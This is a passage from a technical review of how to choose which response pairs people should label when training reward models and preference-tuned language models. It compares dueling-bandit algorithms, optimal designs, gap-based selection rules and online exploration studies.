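The allowance is a number of misplaced items, not a gap in reward. If ten of the sixteen responses are nearly tied and occupy ranks 2 to 11, allowing one mistake in the top four hardly helps, because the algorithm still has to separate the third response from the sixth. Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues show that guessing at random within such a cluster can take far fewer comparisons. A developer with a narrow policy could instead set a tolerance in reward and stop once the interval for the gap falls within it.

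The right tolerance depends on the penalty $\beta$ in policy training. Detecting a reward gap of 0.1 takes about 1,500 labels. At $\beta=1$, that gap would hardly change the optimal policy, but at $\beta=0.1$ it would nearly triple the better response's odds. A gap that takes this many labels to detect could therefore still affect what users see.

### Dueling bandits and double Thompson sampling

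*Dueling bandit* algorithms look for the best item while limiting how often they show poor ones. Researchers judge them by *regret*, which is how far the two items in each comparison fall short of the best one, added up over all comparisons.

"Best" can have several meanings. A *Condorcet winner* beats every other item more than half the time, and a *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of others. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) gives an example in which one item beats every other with probability 0.501, while a second narrowly loses to the first but always beats the rest. The first is the Condorcet winner. With sixteen items, though, its chance of beating a random opponent is 50%, compared with 97% for the second, so the score of Heckel, Shah and colleagues would rank it lower. This conflict cannot arise under Bradley-Terry, because one reward per item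 determines all the probabilities.

Double Thompson sampling, Wu and Liu's algorithm, uses the labels so far to keep a probability distribution over each pair's true winning rate, and chooses items to compare by drawing at random from these distributions. If A has won three of four comparisons with B, B comes out ahead in 19% of draws. If A has won 30 of 40, B comes out ahead in less than 0.1%. The algorithm therefore keeps comparing uncertain pairs and rarely returns to settled ones.

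To choose the first item, the algorithm draws a winning rate for every pair. It picks the item that beats the most others in those draws, excluding any that are unlikely winners based on the intervals. To choose the second, it draws again and picks the strongest challenger, excluding any that have already clearly beaten the first item.

For $K$ items and $T$ comparisons, regret grows at most like $K^2\log T$, or $K\log T+K^2\log\log T$ when there is a Condorcet winner. The proof assumes that no two items tie, and the constants include the inverse square of the distance between each winning probability and one half.

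A regret bound limits the total penalty for choosing poor responses to compare, not the number of labels needed to find the best one. Once a bandit algorithm has found the winner, it compares the winner with itself, which adds no regret but gives no new information. Minimizing regret makes sense for a search engine that has to keep serving good results while it learns. But a paid labeller loses nothing by reading a poor response, so a developer buying labels should care about how informative the labels are. Even an algorithm that finds the winner with few labels may not produce a good training set, because the policy also learns from the losing responses.

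A narrow policy is likely to produce several near-equal winners, which make the search less efficient. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), double Thompson sampling breaks ties at random and so tends to explore all the potential winners, which makes its regret grow with their number. An enhanced version breaks ties according to estimated regret.

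### Getting every sign right

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun apply the logic of active ranking to reward models. They start with a fixed pool of response pairs, a linear reward and Bradley-Terry labels, and aim to predict the better response in every pair, which means getting the sign of each reward gap $\eta^\top\Delta_i$ right. They prefer this aim to finding the best response to each prompt, because a reward model could identify the best of three responses and still put the other two in the wrong order.

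D- and G-optimal designs depend only on the width of the interval around each predicted gap. Zhao and Jun argue that the interval's position matters too. If a gap is 3 plus or minus 2, the developer already knows which response is better. A gap of 0.3 plus or minus 0.8 has a narrower interval, but it includes zero, so either response could still be better.

To find the best allocation, suppose for a moment that the true weights are known. After $N$ labels, the variance of a predicted gap is about $\Delta_i^\top M(w)^{-1}\Delta_i/N$, where $w$ is the design and $M(w)$ the average information per label. The sign is safe once the standard error is small compared with the gap itself. The pair that takes longest determines the total, so the best design solves

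$$\rho^*=\min_w\,\max_i\,\frac{\Delta_i^\top M(w)^{-1}\Delta_i}{(\eta^\top\Delta_i)^2}.$$

G-optimality has a similar numerator but no denominator. In the earlier pool, where some pairs differ only in formality and others only in humour, D- and G-optimality split 1,000 labels evenly. If the formality pairs have a reward gap of 0.4 and the humour pairs one of 0.1, the active ranking objective gives about 940 labels to humour. Both predicted gaps are then about 1.5 standard errors from zero. The even split would give formality more labels than it needs and humour too few, with the formality gap 4.5 standard errors from zero and the humour gap 1.1.

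The developer does not know the true weights, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal design, then repeatedly fits the reward, removes pairs whose estimated gaps are clearly different from zero, and recomputes the design for the rest. The guarantee also requires a second round of labels on the chosen pairs.

The main term in the label complexity is $\rho^*$ multiplied by logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun prove a lower bound for any method that always reaches the required accuracy. $\rho^*$ is at most 1.2 times the corresponding term in that bound if no true gap is larger than 2, and at most 19 times if gaps go up to 5. The method is therefore closest to the theoretical limit on narrow policies, but the limit is high there because the gaps are small.

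Their simpler greedy rule needs no design calculation. It chooses the pair with the largest value of

$$D_i-|\hat g_i|,$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the estimated reward gap and $D_i$ is half the width of its interval. This is the amount by which the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. The table compares three made-up pairs.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Half-width minus estimated gap |
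|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A rule based on width alone would choose A, whose sign is already known. Uncertainty sampling would choose C, which has the smallest estimated gap but little uncertainty left. The greedy rule chooses B.

Wider intervals give more weight to $D_i$ and move the rule towards choosing by width, while narrower ones move it towards uncertainty sampling. With 100 distinct pairs and a 5% failure rate, the theoretical half-width is about 6.9 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

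The rule also treats near-duplicates and near-ties differently. If two responses have almost the same features, $D_i$ is small from the start, so the rule gives the pair low priority. A tied pair with very different features has a wide interval, so it is labelled early.

### Where the saving comes from

To show how much position can matter, Zhao and Jun construct a pool of $d$ pairs, each measuring a different feature. The reward gap is a small $\epsilon$ for the last pair and 1 for every other pair. The last pair needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labels, and each of the others needs only a constant number.

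A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval cycles through the pool almost evenly. By the time the hard pair has enough labels, every other pair has about as many, so the rule needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels in total. The greedy rule stops labeling each easy pair once its sign is clear, so it needs on the order of $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With $d=100$ pairs and $\epsilon=0.1$, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

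Active Preference Optimization uses the width-based rule in this comparison. Das and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee much faster learning than this rule in the worst case. Their proof is compatible with the result of the comparison, because a method can be nearly optimal on the hardest problems and still be inefficient on easier ones.

Narrowing makes problems harder in this sense. If half of the 100 pairs had a gap of 0.1, the greedy rule would need about 5,050 labels in the same units, only a twofold saving. If all 100 did, it would save nothing. The rule saves labels when easy pairs are mixed with hard ones, and a policy whose responses are all nearly tied produces few easy pairs.

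The algorithm can also use most of its labels on a decision of little value. If the last gap were 0.01, that one pair would need 10,000 of the 10,100 labels. If the pair were exactly tied, the algorithm would never finish, so Zhao and Jun assume there are no ties. In practice, a developer would have to add a tolerance or a fixed limit on the number of labels.

Getting the sign of every reward gap right also doesn't guarantee a good policy. If a reward model doubled every gap, the signs would still be correct, but training on it would have the same effect as halving $\beta$. Unequal errors would be worse, since no single value of $\beta$ could correct them. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

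### How the rules performed

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to turn the responses into fixed features, and trained only a linear reward on those features. Each method selected pairs in batches of 50, and they averaged the results over 50 runs.

The greedy rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design, Active Preference Optimization and selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in shuffled order and takes those that are still uncertain. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute D-optimal design's pattern to its ignoring the labels, but their formula for it uses the current reward estimates,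 so the labels must have some effect.

In the next test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and each trained reward model selected one response per prompt. Two larger reward models then judged the selections. On average, both scored the greedy rule's selections higher than those of any of the five alternatives at all three labelling budgets. The advantage was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, and some confidence intervals included zero.

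The experiment uses real human labels, unlike most tests of optimal designs, but the dataset has only one fixed label for each pair. The theory assumes that a developer can request new labels for the same pair until it is clear which response people prefer. The experiment therefore tests whether the rule chooses useful pairs to label once, but it can't test whether the rule saves as many repeated labels as the theory predicts.

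A separate test of the design algorithm used simulated data with 100 pairs and 15 features. Sixty pairs were easy, with reward gaps between 0.61 and 1. The other forty were near-duplicates with gaps between about 0.045 and 0.09, and the two responses in each of these pairs differed along the same direction. After about 10,000 labels and after 20,000, the algorithm had established which response had the higher reward in more pairs than any of the five alternatives had.

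Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it concentrated on the forty hard pairs, which left wide intervals around many of the easy ones. The test counted a sign as established when the estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty. That criterion is close to what the algorithm is designed to achieve, and it doesn't directly measure how many signs were correct. The test's larger budget also amounts to 200 labels per pair, while preference datasets usually have one to five.

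### When every item is new

A language model keeps producing new responses, so a developer may label each pair only once. One label can't establish which response people prefer when they split 55–45. In their original forms, elimination, sorting and double Thompson sampling carry nothing over to the next batch, because all their evidence is about particular items.

If the reward is linear in features shared across pairs, the number of labels needed depends on the number of features rather than the number of pairs. With $d$ features and a D-optimal design on near-tied pairs, the variance of any predicted gap in the pool is at most $4d/N$ after $N$ labels. For a gap of 0.2 to be 1.96 standard errors from zero, the developer needs about $384d$ labels. With 100 features, that is 38,400 labels, whether the pool contains a thousand pairs or a million. Labelling a thousand such pairs separately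 would take about 380,000. With 4,096 features, the shared approach would need about 1.6 million, so it saves labels only when the pool has more pairs than the reward has features.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* applies this sharing to a dueling bandit in which each prompt is a new context. Its bound on the number of queries grows with the square of the number of features divided by the square of the gap, and does not depend on how many responses the policy can write. Close calls therefore still need many queries, but each label now helps with every pair that differs in the same features.

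Sharing also changes which decisions are worth settling. Zhao and Jun's objective is to correctly identify the signs of the pairs in the current pool, but after the next update the policy will write different responses. If those responses differ in features that hardly vary in the current pool, a reward model can get every current sign right and still score the new responses incorrectly.

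## Should people see close calls or clear contrasts?

Optimal designs and active ranking algorithms mostly select pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, and many are close calls. Several teams have instead found that language models learn more from clear contrasts, in which one response is much better than the other. Others recommend pairs with a moderate gap between the responses.

### Why show close calls?

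The statistical case for close calls is that a developer learns little from a predictable label.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) argue in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* that training on a pair the policy already separates widely hardly changes the policy. The size of a DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the reward gap that the policy currently implies in favour of the winner. This factor is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. A pair of near-duplicate responses also produces only a small update, even at a gap of 0.

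They tested the idea on four public datasets, one of which records human preferences. They used a model already trained with DPO to compute the implied gap for every labelled pair, then trained new models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Compared with training on a random 10%, this raised reward models' RewardBench scores by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points and DPO-trained policies' length-adjusted win rates by 0.9 to 1.3 points.

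But the selected pairs may not have been near-ties. The team ranked gaps from most negative to most positive, and a gap is negative when the selecting model scores the losing response higher. If that model disagreed with 20% of the labels, the selected tenth would contain only its strongest disagreements and none of the closest calls. The rule also works only on pairs that are already labeled, so it reduces training time but not annotation.

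Another reason to show people similar responses is that, according to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the crucial comparisons in reasoning tasks are between correct solutions and plausible near-misses. The two solutions are worded similarly, but a person who spots the error may strongly prefer the correct one.

### Why show clear contrasts?

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided the response pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings, which a language model had assigned. They used DPO to train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each group. Training on pairs with larger rating differences produced higher win rates.

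*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports a similar test, also with 5,000 pairs per group. On one measure of instruction following, models scored 80.9 after training on pairs with a rating gap of 1, 82.9 with a gap of 2, and 83.2 with a gap of 3 or more. Most of the improvement came from avoiding the closest pairs. The paper attributes the improvement to the judge's errors being less likely to reverse a pair's ranking when the gap is wide.

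Random errors also make fitted reward gaps too small. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the judge adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. The better response then wins about 65% of the time instead of 73%, which corresponds to a fitted gap of about 0.6. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) proposes offsetting this shrinkage by choosing pairs with large measured gaps, which tend to be overestimates. Training on 10% of UltraFeedback chosen this way scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, than training on the whole dataset. But the overestimates may not cancel the shrinkage exactly, so this argument suits a developer who wants a better policy more than one who wants accurate rewards.

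Noise may not be the whole explanation. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked pairs by how badly models trained on other pairs predicted their labels. Training on the hardest pairs lowered performance, and flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. This makes systematic mislabelling unlikely, but it doesn't rule out random labels, which would still be random after flipping. Gao and colleagues conclude that the hard pairs exceed a model's capacity. In their tests, a model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%.

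Whether close pairs help also depends on the training method. Pang and colleagues found that close pairs that harmed DPO became useful when the model just imitated the preferred response. They suspect that DPO has trouble with similar texts because it can lower the probability of both while widening the gap between them. But imitation makes little use of the comparison. If two responses are almost equally good, a developer might get the same benefit by imitating either one, without paying for a label.

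*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) supports clear contrasts with a theorem. It shows that DPO can converge faster on pairs with a large gap in reward when the policy also gives the higher-reward response a higher probability.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Clear contrasts can help even when both responses are poor. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, even if the better one is no better than what the model already writes. Preference training could then take the model beyond the level of the better response, although imitating that response would be useless or harmful.

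Their simplest experiment measured how many bold section headings a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote. It began at 5.9 per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the count to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, so the model learned to write more headings but went far beyond the three in the preferred responses. Reversing the labels reduced the count to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1.

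In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues compared response pairs from two small models with the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model. The Tülu 3 data used strong models to write responses and GPT-4o to judge them. In the small-model pairs, the preferred response always came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the other from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training the same model on the Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0.

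They also give a proof for a simplified case in which each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space and its accuracy depends on the angle to the true direction. Suppose a student is right 80% of the time and two teachers are right 60% and 56% of the time. Preferring the better teacher's answers moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, which points partly towards the true direction because the better teacher is closer to it. The teachers' errors also push the student sideways, but in many dimensions they are usually almost perpendicular to the student's own errors. The student therefore improves for most pairs of teachers if training stops in time.

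More contrast did not always help. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved until the average gap between the paired responses reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were much better than the student's own, so DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

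### Gaps between the extremes

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested gap size on responses from a single model. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and marked seven points in the distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. These points make 21 possible pairs. The team trained four models on each type of pair, which produced 84 policies.

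The most effective pairs usually had a winner two standard deviations above the mean and a loser two below it. Trained on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than when trained on the best and worst of the 200 responses. When the loser was only one standard deviation below the winner, the win rate was 34.6%. Training on the best-and-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but a weaker policy, which suggests overfitting.

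A gap of four standard deviations is moderate only compared with the extremes. If rewards are normally distributed, it is larger than the gap in 99.5% of random pairs. *TPO* (2024) also reports that DPO on mathematics worked best when the losing responses had moderate rewards.

### Thirty models and nine selection rules

The most direct comparison of selection rules is *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a paper published at ICML 2026. For each prompt, it generated a response with each of 30 open-weight models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. The system prompt asked each model for helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. A selection rule then picked one of the 435 possible pairs of responses.

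An ensemble of 20 small networks, built on a frozen reward model, scored each response. The average score was the estimate of the response's quality, and the spread of the scores set lower and upper bounds on it. A large Qwen model then rated the responses from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average rating won. The team updated the ensemble after every batch of 64 prompts.

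The paper introduces two rules for finding pairs with a large gap in reward. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) randomly draws a possible reward for each response between that response's bounds and picks the response with the highest draw, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB skips the random draws and compares the response that has the highest upper bound against the one that has the lowest lower bound, since this pair has the largest gap the bounds allow.

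Five made-up responses show how these rules differ from dueling bandits:

| Response | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| C | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.3 | 1.7 |
| E | −1.9 | −1.1 |

DeltaUCB compares A with E. DRTS usually does the same, but picks B instead of A in 17% of draws. Double Thompson sampling looks for the best response, so it compares A with B. InfoMax picks the pair whose winning probability has the widest interval, so it compares C with D.

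The team applied each rule to the roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, as a policy using DPO and separately as a reward model. The downstream gain is the policy's average improvement on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The reward gain is the reward model's improvement on RewardBench 2.

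| Rule | Pair selected | Average rating gap | Downstream gain | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 1.0 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses, against one of the other three | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 3.3 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 1.6 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain outcome | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
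| Double Thompson | Two likely winners | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | Safest winner and its toughest rival | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | Likely best and likely worst | 2.8 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2.6 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The team treats differences of at least 0.008 downstream and 0.02 on the reward benchmark as significant. By that standard, both new rules beat random selection downstream, and with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs they outperformed random selection with 60,000. DeltaQwen, which follows the delta learning recipe and needs no judge, did best. Its lead over DRTS came entirely from the chat benchmark. On the other three, the average gain was 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random selection.

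The reward results are less clear. InfoMax beat random selection by 0.019, just under the threshold, even though its pairs were only half as far apart. DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection by 0.034 and 0.061, but when the team reran both rules with five random seeds, they gained 0.277 and 0.282 on average, almost the same as random selection's 0.278. The team had also tuned the active rules' settings on the benchmarks, while random selection had no such settings. However, DeltaUCB beat random selection by at least 0.023 on each of four prompt collections.

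DeltaQwen's reward gain was by far the smallest. *ActiveUltraFeedback* attributes this to a lack of variety, since every pair came from the same two models. A reward model could score well on such data by learning to recognize the larger model's style.

### Is it the gap, the winner or the training method?

According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with better winners, and the choice of loser often matters less. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* data, however, winners had almost the same average rating (4.75) under the UltraFeedback rule and DRTS, while losers averaged 3.81 under the UltraFeedback rule and 1.97 under DRTS. The downstream gains with DPO were 0.036 for the UltraFeedback rule and 0.127 for DRTS, so winner quality cannot explain the difference.

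Most of the difference disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO with different loss functions. The UltraFeedback rule gained 0.135 and DRTS gained 0.158 with IPO, and both gained 0.181 with SimPO. The advantage of DRTS over random selection fell from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. In separate tests, the standard deviation of SimPO results across seeds was also 0.015. Choosing pairs with large gaps therefore seems to solve a problem that is partly specific to DPO.

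### How far do the answers conflict?

Some of the findings do conflict. Qi and colleagues select pairs with a low implied gap. Gao and colleagues discard such pairs because the difficulty score they use rises as the gap falls. But the two teams calculated the gap with different models. Qi and colleagues used a strong outside model, and the pairs where it disagrees with the labels may be useful exceptions. Gao and colleagues used models trained on the other half of the same dataset.

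Beating the full dataset also doesn't show which size of gap is best. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues beat the full dataset by keeping the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps. Qi and colleagues kept the 10% with the smallest gaps, and roughly matched the full dataset on one measure of win rate and beat it on another. Deng and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between the gaps that a separate reward model assigns and those that a DPO policy implies, so a pair that is close by one measure can be far apart by the other.

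Other disagreements come from differences in what the labels are used for. If people split 55–45 on a pair, the minority votes help estimate a reward because they show that the gap is small. But those same votes push a policy trained on each pair once in the wrong direction. DPO minimizes the same kind of loss as a reward model and could average out these errors with enough related pairs, but a large policy trained on a few thousand labels may not.

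Delta learning is the most extreme example of this difference. Geng and colleagues used model size to decide which response to prefer before anyone judged the pair, and this rule agreed with GPT-4o 80.5% of the time. The pairs were useful for training, but human labels would have added little. A developer could let a reward model label the clear contrasts and pay people to label the uncertain pairs, but might then never discover where the reward model is confidently wrong.

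The candidate pool also limits which pairs a rule can choose. With 30 models of very different sizes, there is nearly always a pair with a large gap in quality. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* limited the pool to the 15 largest models, the downstream gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With five of the largest and five of the smallest, it was 0.090. The pool of the 15 largest models is the paper's closest approximation to a narrowed policy, but it is imperfect because many of those models are much stronger than the model in training. The smaller gain could therefore reflect the same problem as Geng and colleagues' pairs of strong models.

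The evidence favours large gaps for a DPO dataset drawn from many models. Gap size has a smaller and less consistent effect on a reward model, and variety seems to matter more. D-optimal selection, which Shen and colleagues found best for reward models, selects for variety directly. The experiment by Xiao and colleagues is the most relevant to a policy that generates its own candidates, although their models had not been through repeated rounds of preference training, and their labels came from a reward model.

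### What a narrow policy can offer

Suppose the rewards of a policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best and worst of sixteen responses then differ by about 3.5 on average, and at that gap the better one wins 97% of comparisons. If the standard deviation falls to 0.2, the gap falls to 0.7 and the win rate to 67%. The developer also has to use a reward model to guess which responses are best and worst. If the model's errors are as large as the real differences, the true gap between the responses it scores highest and lowest shrinks further, to an average of 0.5.

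When gaps are this small, preferring close calls and preferring clear contrasts mostly lead to the same choice. The gaps are well below 2.4, where a label gives the most information about a feature that people value, so the available pair with the largest gap is also the most informative. The two approaches still differ on features whose value is unknown, because a rule that selects only for large predicted gaps would skip pairs of very different responses that are predicted to tie.

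An experiment on a narrowed policy could separate the explanations for why close pairs do badly. The developer would sample many responses per prompt, form groups of close and distant pairs, and change one thing at a time:

| Possible reason close pairs do badly | Change to test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | Collect ten labels per pair and use the majority | Close pairs catch up |
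| DPO handles them badly | Train a reward model or use SimPO on the same labels | Close pairs catch up |
| Worse winners | Use the same winner in both groups and change only the loser | The groups perform equally well |
| Responses too alike | Choose close pairs with large feature differences | These do better than near-duplicates |

Ten labels on one close pair cost as much as one label on each of ten distant pairs, so the developer would also need to compare the groups at equal cost. People would have to supply at least some of the labels, because the developer could not learn how much human disagreement matters from a judge model that gives the same answer each time it judges a pair.

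## Does selection beat random choice when the policy writes its own candidates?

Two studies from 2026 tested selection on policies that generate their own candidates and keep training on the labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues found that their method needed less than a tenth as many labels as offline training, while *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no consistent gain. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first is not a comparison with random selection and the two teams chose pairs by nearly opposite rules.

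### Where the tenfold saving comes from

Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy under the offline, periodic and online schemes described earlier. The offline and periodic schemes used random pairs. In the online scheme, the simulated annotator judged either a random pair of the sixteen responses or, in a second version, the pair whose predicted winning probability varied most across their 100 small networks. Online training with this selection method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

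The saving comes from the combination of online updating, selection, and a change that stabilizes training. Online updating keeps the reward model up to date with the current policy's responses. It also gets more use out of each label. After each batch, the policy trains on the labelled pairs, on the responses to the same prompts that the reward model scores highest and lowest, and on responses to 64 new prompts that have no labels. Only a quarter of the pairs in an update have labels.

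The stabilizing change is an "affirmative nudge". For each response in a pair, the policy update is proportional to

$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that this response wins, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Without $\epsilon$, the win rate eventually fell sharply. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the fall, but produced worse policies than the nudge did.

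If $p$ is 0.6 for the better response and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the update pushes the better response up with weight 0.12 and the worse one down with weight 0.08, instead of 0.10 each. In an exact tie, it pushes both up slightly. Since the candidates contain only the five most probable tokens at each step, adding $\epsilon$ tends to move probability to those five from all the others. This may stop the policy from drifting into unlikely text, but it could also make its responses less varied.

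Both online versions include the nudge, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of selection. The version with selection also computes rewards with a larger final network, but that network did not improve the other methods. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, online training with random pairs helps but does not close the gap. Asghari and colleagues plot the difference but do not convert it into a number of labels. If, for example, online training with random pairs needed 60,000 labels to match the offline result, selection would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of three, and the other changes would reduce it by a slightly larger factor.

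*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, an earlier study by an overlapping team, better isolated the effect of selection by keeping the policy fixed. The labels trained only a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 responses to each new prompt. When double Thompson sampling chose the pairs, the reward model needed about a tenth as many labels to match its performance with 30,000 random pairs. Selection alone can therefore save many labels in a simulation, at least with 100 candidates from a policy that never narrows. The test also suits double Thompson sampling because both look for the best response. The same rule did worse than random selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

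Choosing the pair with the most variable prediction, as in the later study, worked very well early on but then fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The team suggests that this rule kept selecting pairs that gave more information about responses that earlier labels had already shown to be poor. Online training should reduce this problem, because the policy gradually stops writing those responses.

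### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. They did not measure this 1,000-fold saving. They fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method, and extended both curves.

Their training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times that many labels. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at a million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for their method as for offline training. If $b$ were 1.8 times as large instead, the projected saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. Even if the projection were accurate, it would measure the saving from the whole method, not from selection alone.

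The simulated annotator also measured the win rates, so, as in the ActiveDPO experiments, a policy could score well by learning its quirks.

### What the variance rule selects

The rule that Asghari and colleagues used is close to an optimal design for a single pair. Suppose the reward is linear and $H$ is the information collected so far. If the networks' disagreement reflects the remaining uncertainty about the weights and is not too large, the variance of the predicted probability is roughly

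$$\big(p(1-p)\big)^2\,\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta.$$

Greedy D-optimal selection ranks pairs by the same expression as the variance rule, but without the square on $p(1-p)$. Both rules favour pairs whose responses differ in directions that earlier labels have not measured, but the variance rule avoids predictable pairs more strongly. For a given feature difference, a pair with a reward gap of 3 scores 18% as much as a tie under D-optimal selection, but only 3% as much under the variance rule. The variance rule also treats each prompt separately, so the 64 pairs in a batch can all measure the same thing.

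In the drinking-water example from the first section, the rule ranked the pair "positive" and "Neutral." above a pair that said "positive" in two ways. Another prompt gives an article about Executive Order 6102, a 1933 American order against hoarding gold, and asks for the main reason for the order. The least informative pair is two almost identical sentences. In the most informative pair, both responses give the same reason, but one explains the gold standard and the Depression while the other quotes the article. A label on this pair still provides evidence about what kind of support people like in an answer.

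Asghari and colleagues generated these examples before the reward model had seen any labels. The networks' outputs differ at that point only because their random starting weights differ, and they tend to differ more when the model represents two responses very differently. The examples therefore show that the rule avoids near-duplicates, but not whether it can find the pairs on which people's preferences are still uncertain after thousands of labels.

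### A different rule, and no consistent gain

*Random Is Hard to Beat* used online DPO on four models of about 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The annotator was one of three reward models or one of three versions of GPT-5. The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with three runs for each combination of task, annotator, model and selection rule.

The active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, where the policy spreads its probability over many responses. From those prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest absolute gap in implicit reward. These are pairs whose outcome the policy predicts confidently, the kind the variance rule avoids. The active rule also doesn't account for whether earlier pairs have already measured the same features, so its failure is not evidence against optimal designs.

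Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, annotator and model, and the active rule had it in the other 10. With GPT-5 models as annotators, random selection was ahead in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 percentage points. In the three that used instruction-following prompts, the policy beat its starting point 53% to 58% of the time with random selection, but barely improved with the active rule, winning 49% to 52% of the time.

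On the harmlessness task with two of the annotators, the active rule did prevent Gemma-2B's general abilities from collapsing. The table gives the average percentage-point change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Gemma-2B's task and annotator | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
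| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | +0.30 ± 0.56 | +0.23 ± 0.37 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | +0.33 ± 0.10 | +0.79 ± 0.05 |
| Instruction following, DeBERTa | +1.20 ± 0.70 | +1.37 ± 0.41 |
| Instruction following, Skywork | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

A standard deviation larger than the average loss suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. For example, the first figure in the table could come from one run losing about 28 points while the other two hardly changed.

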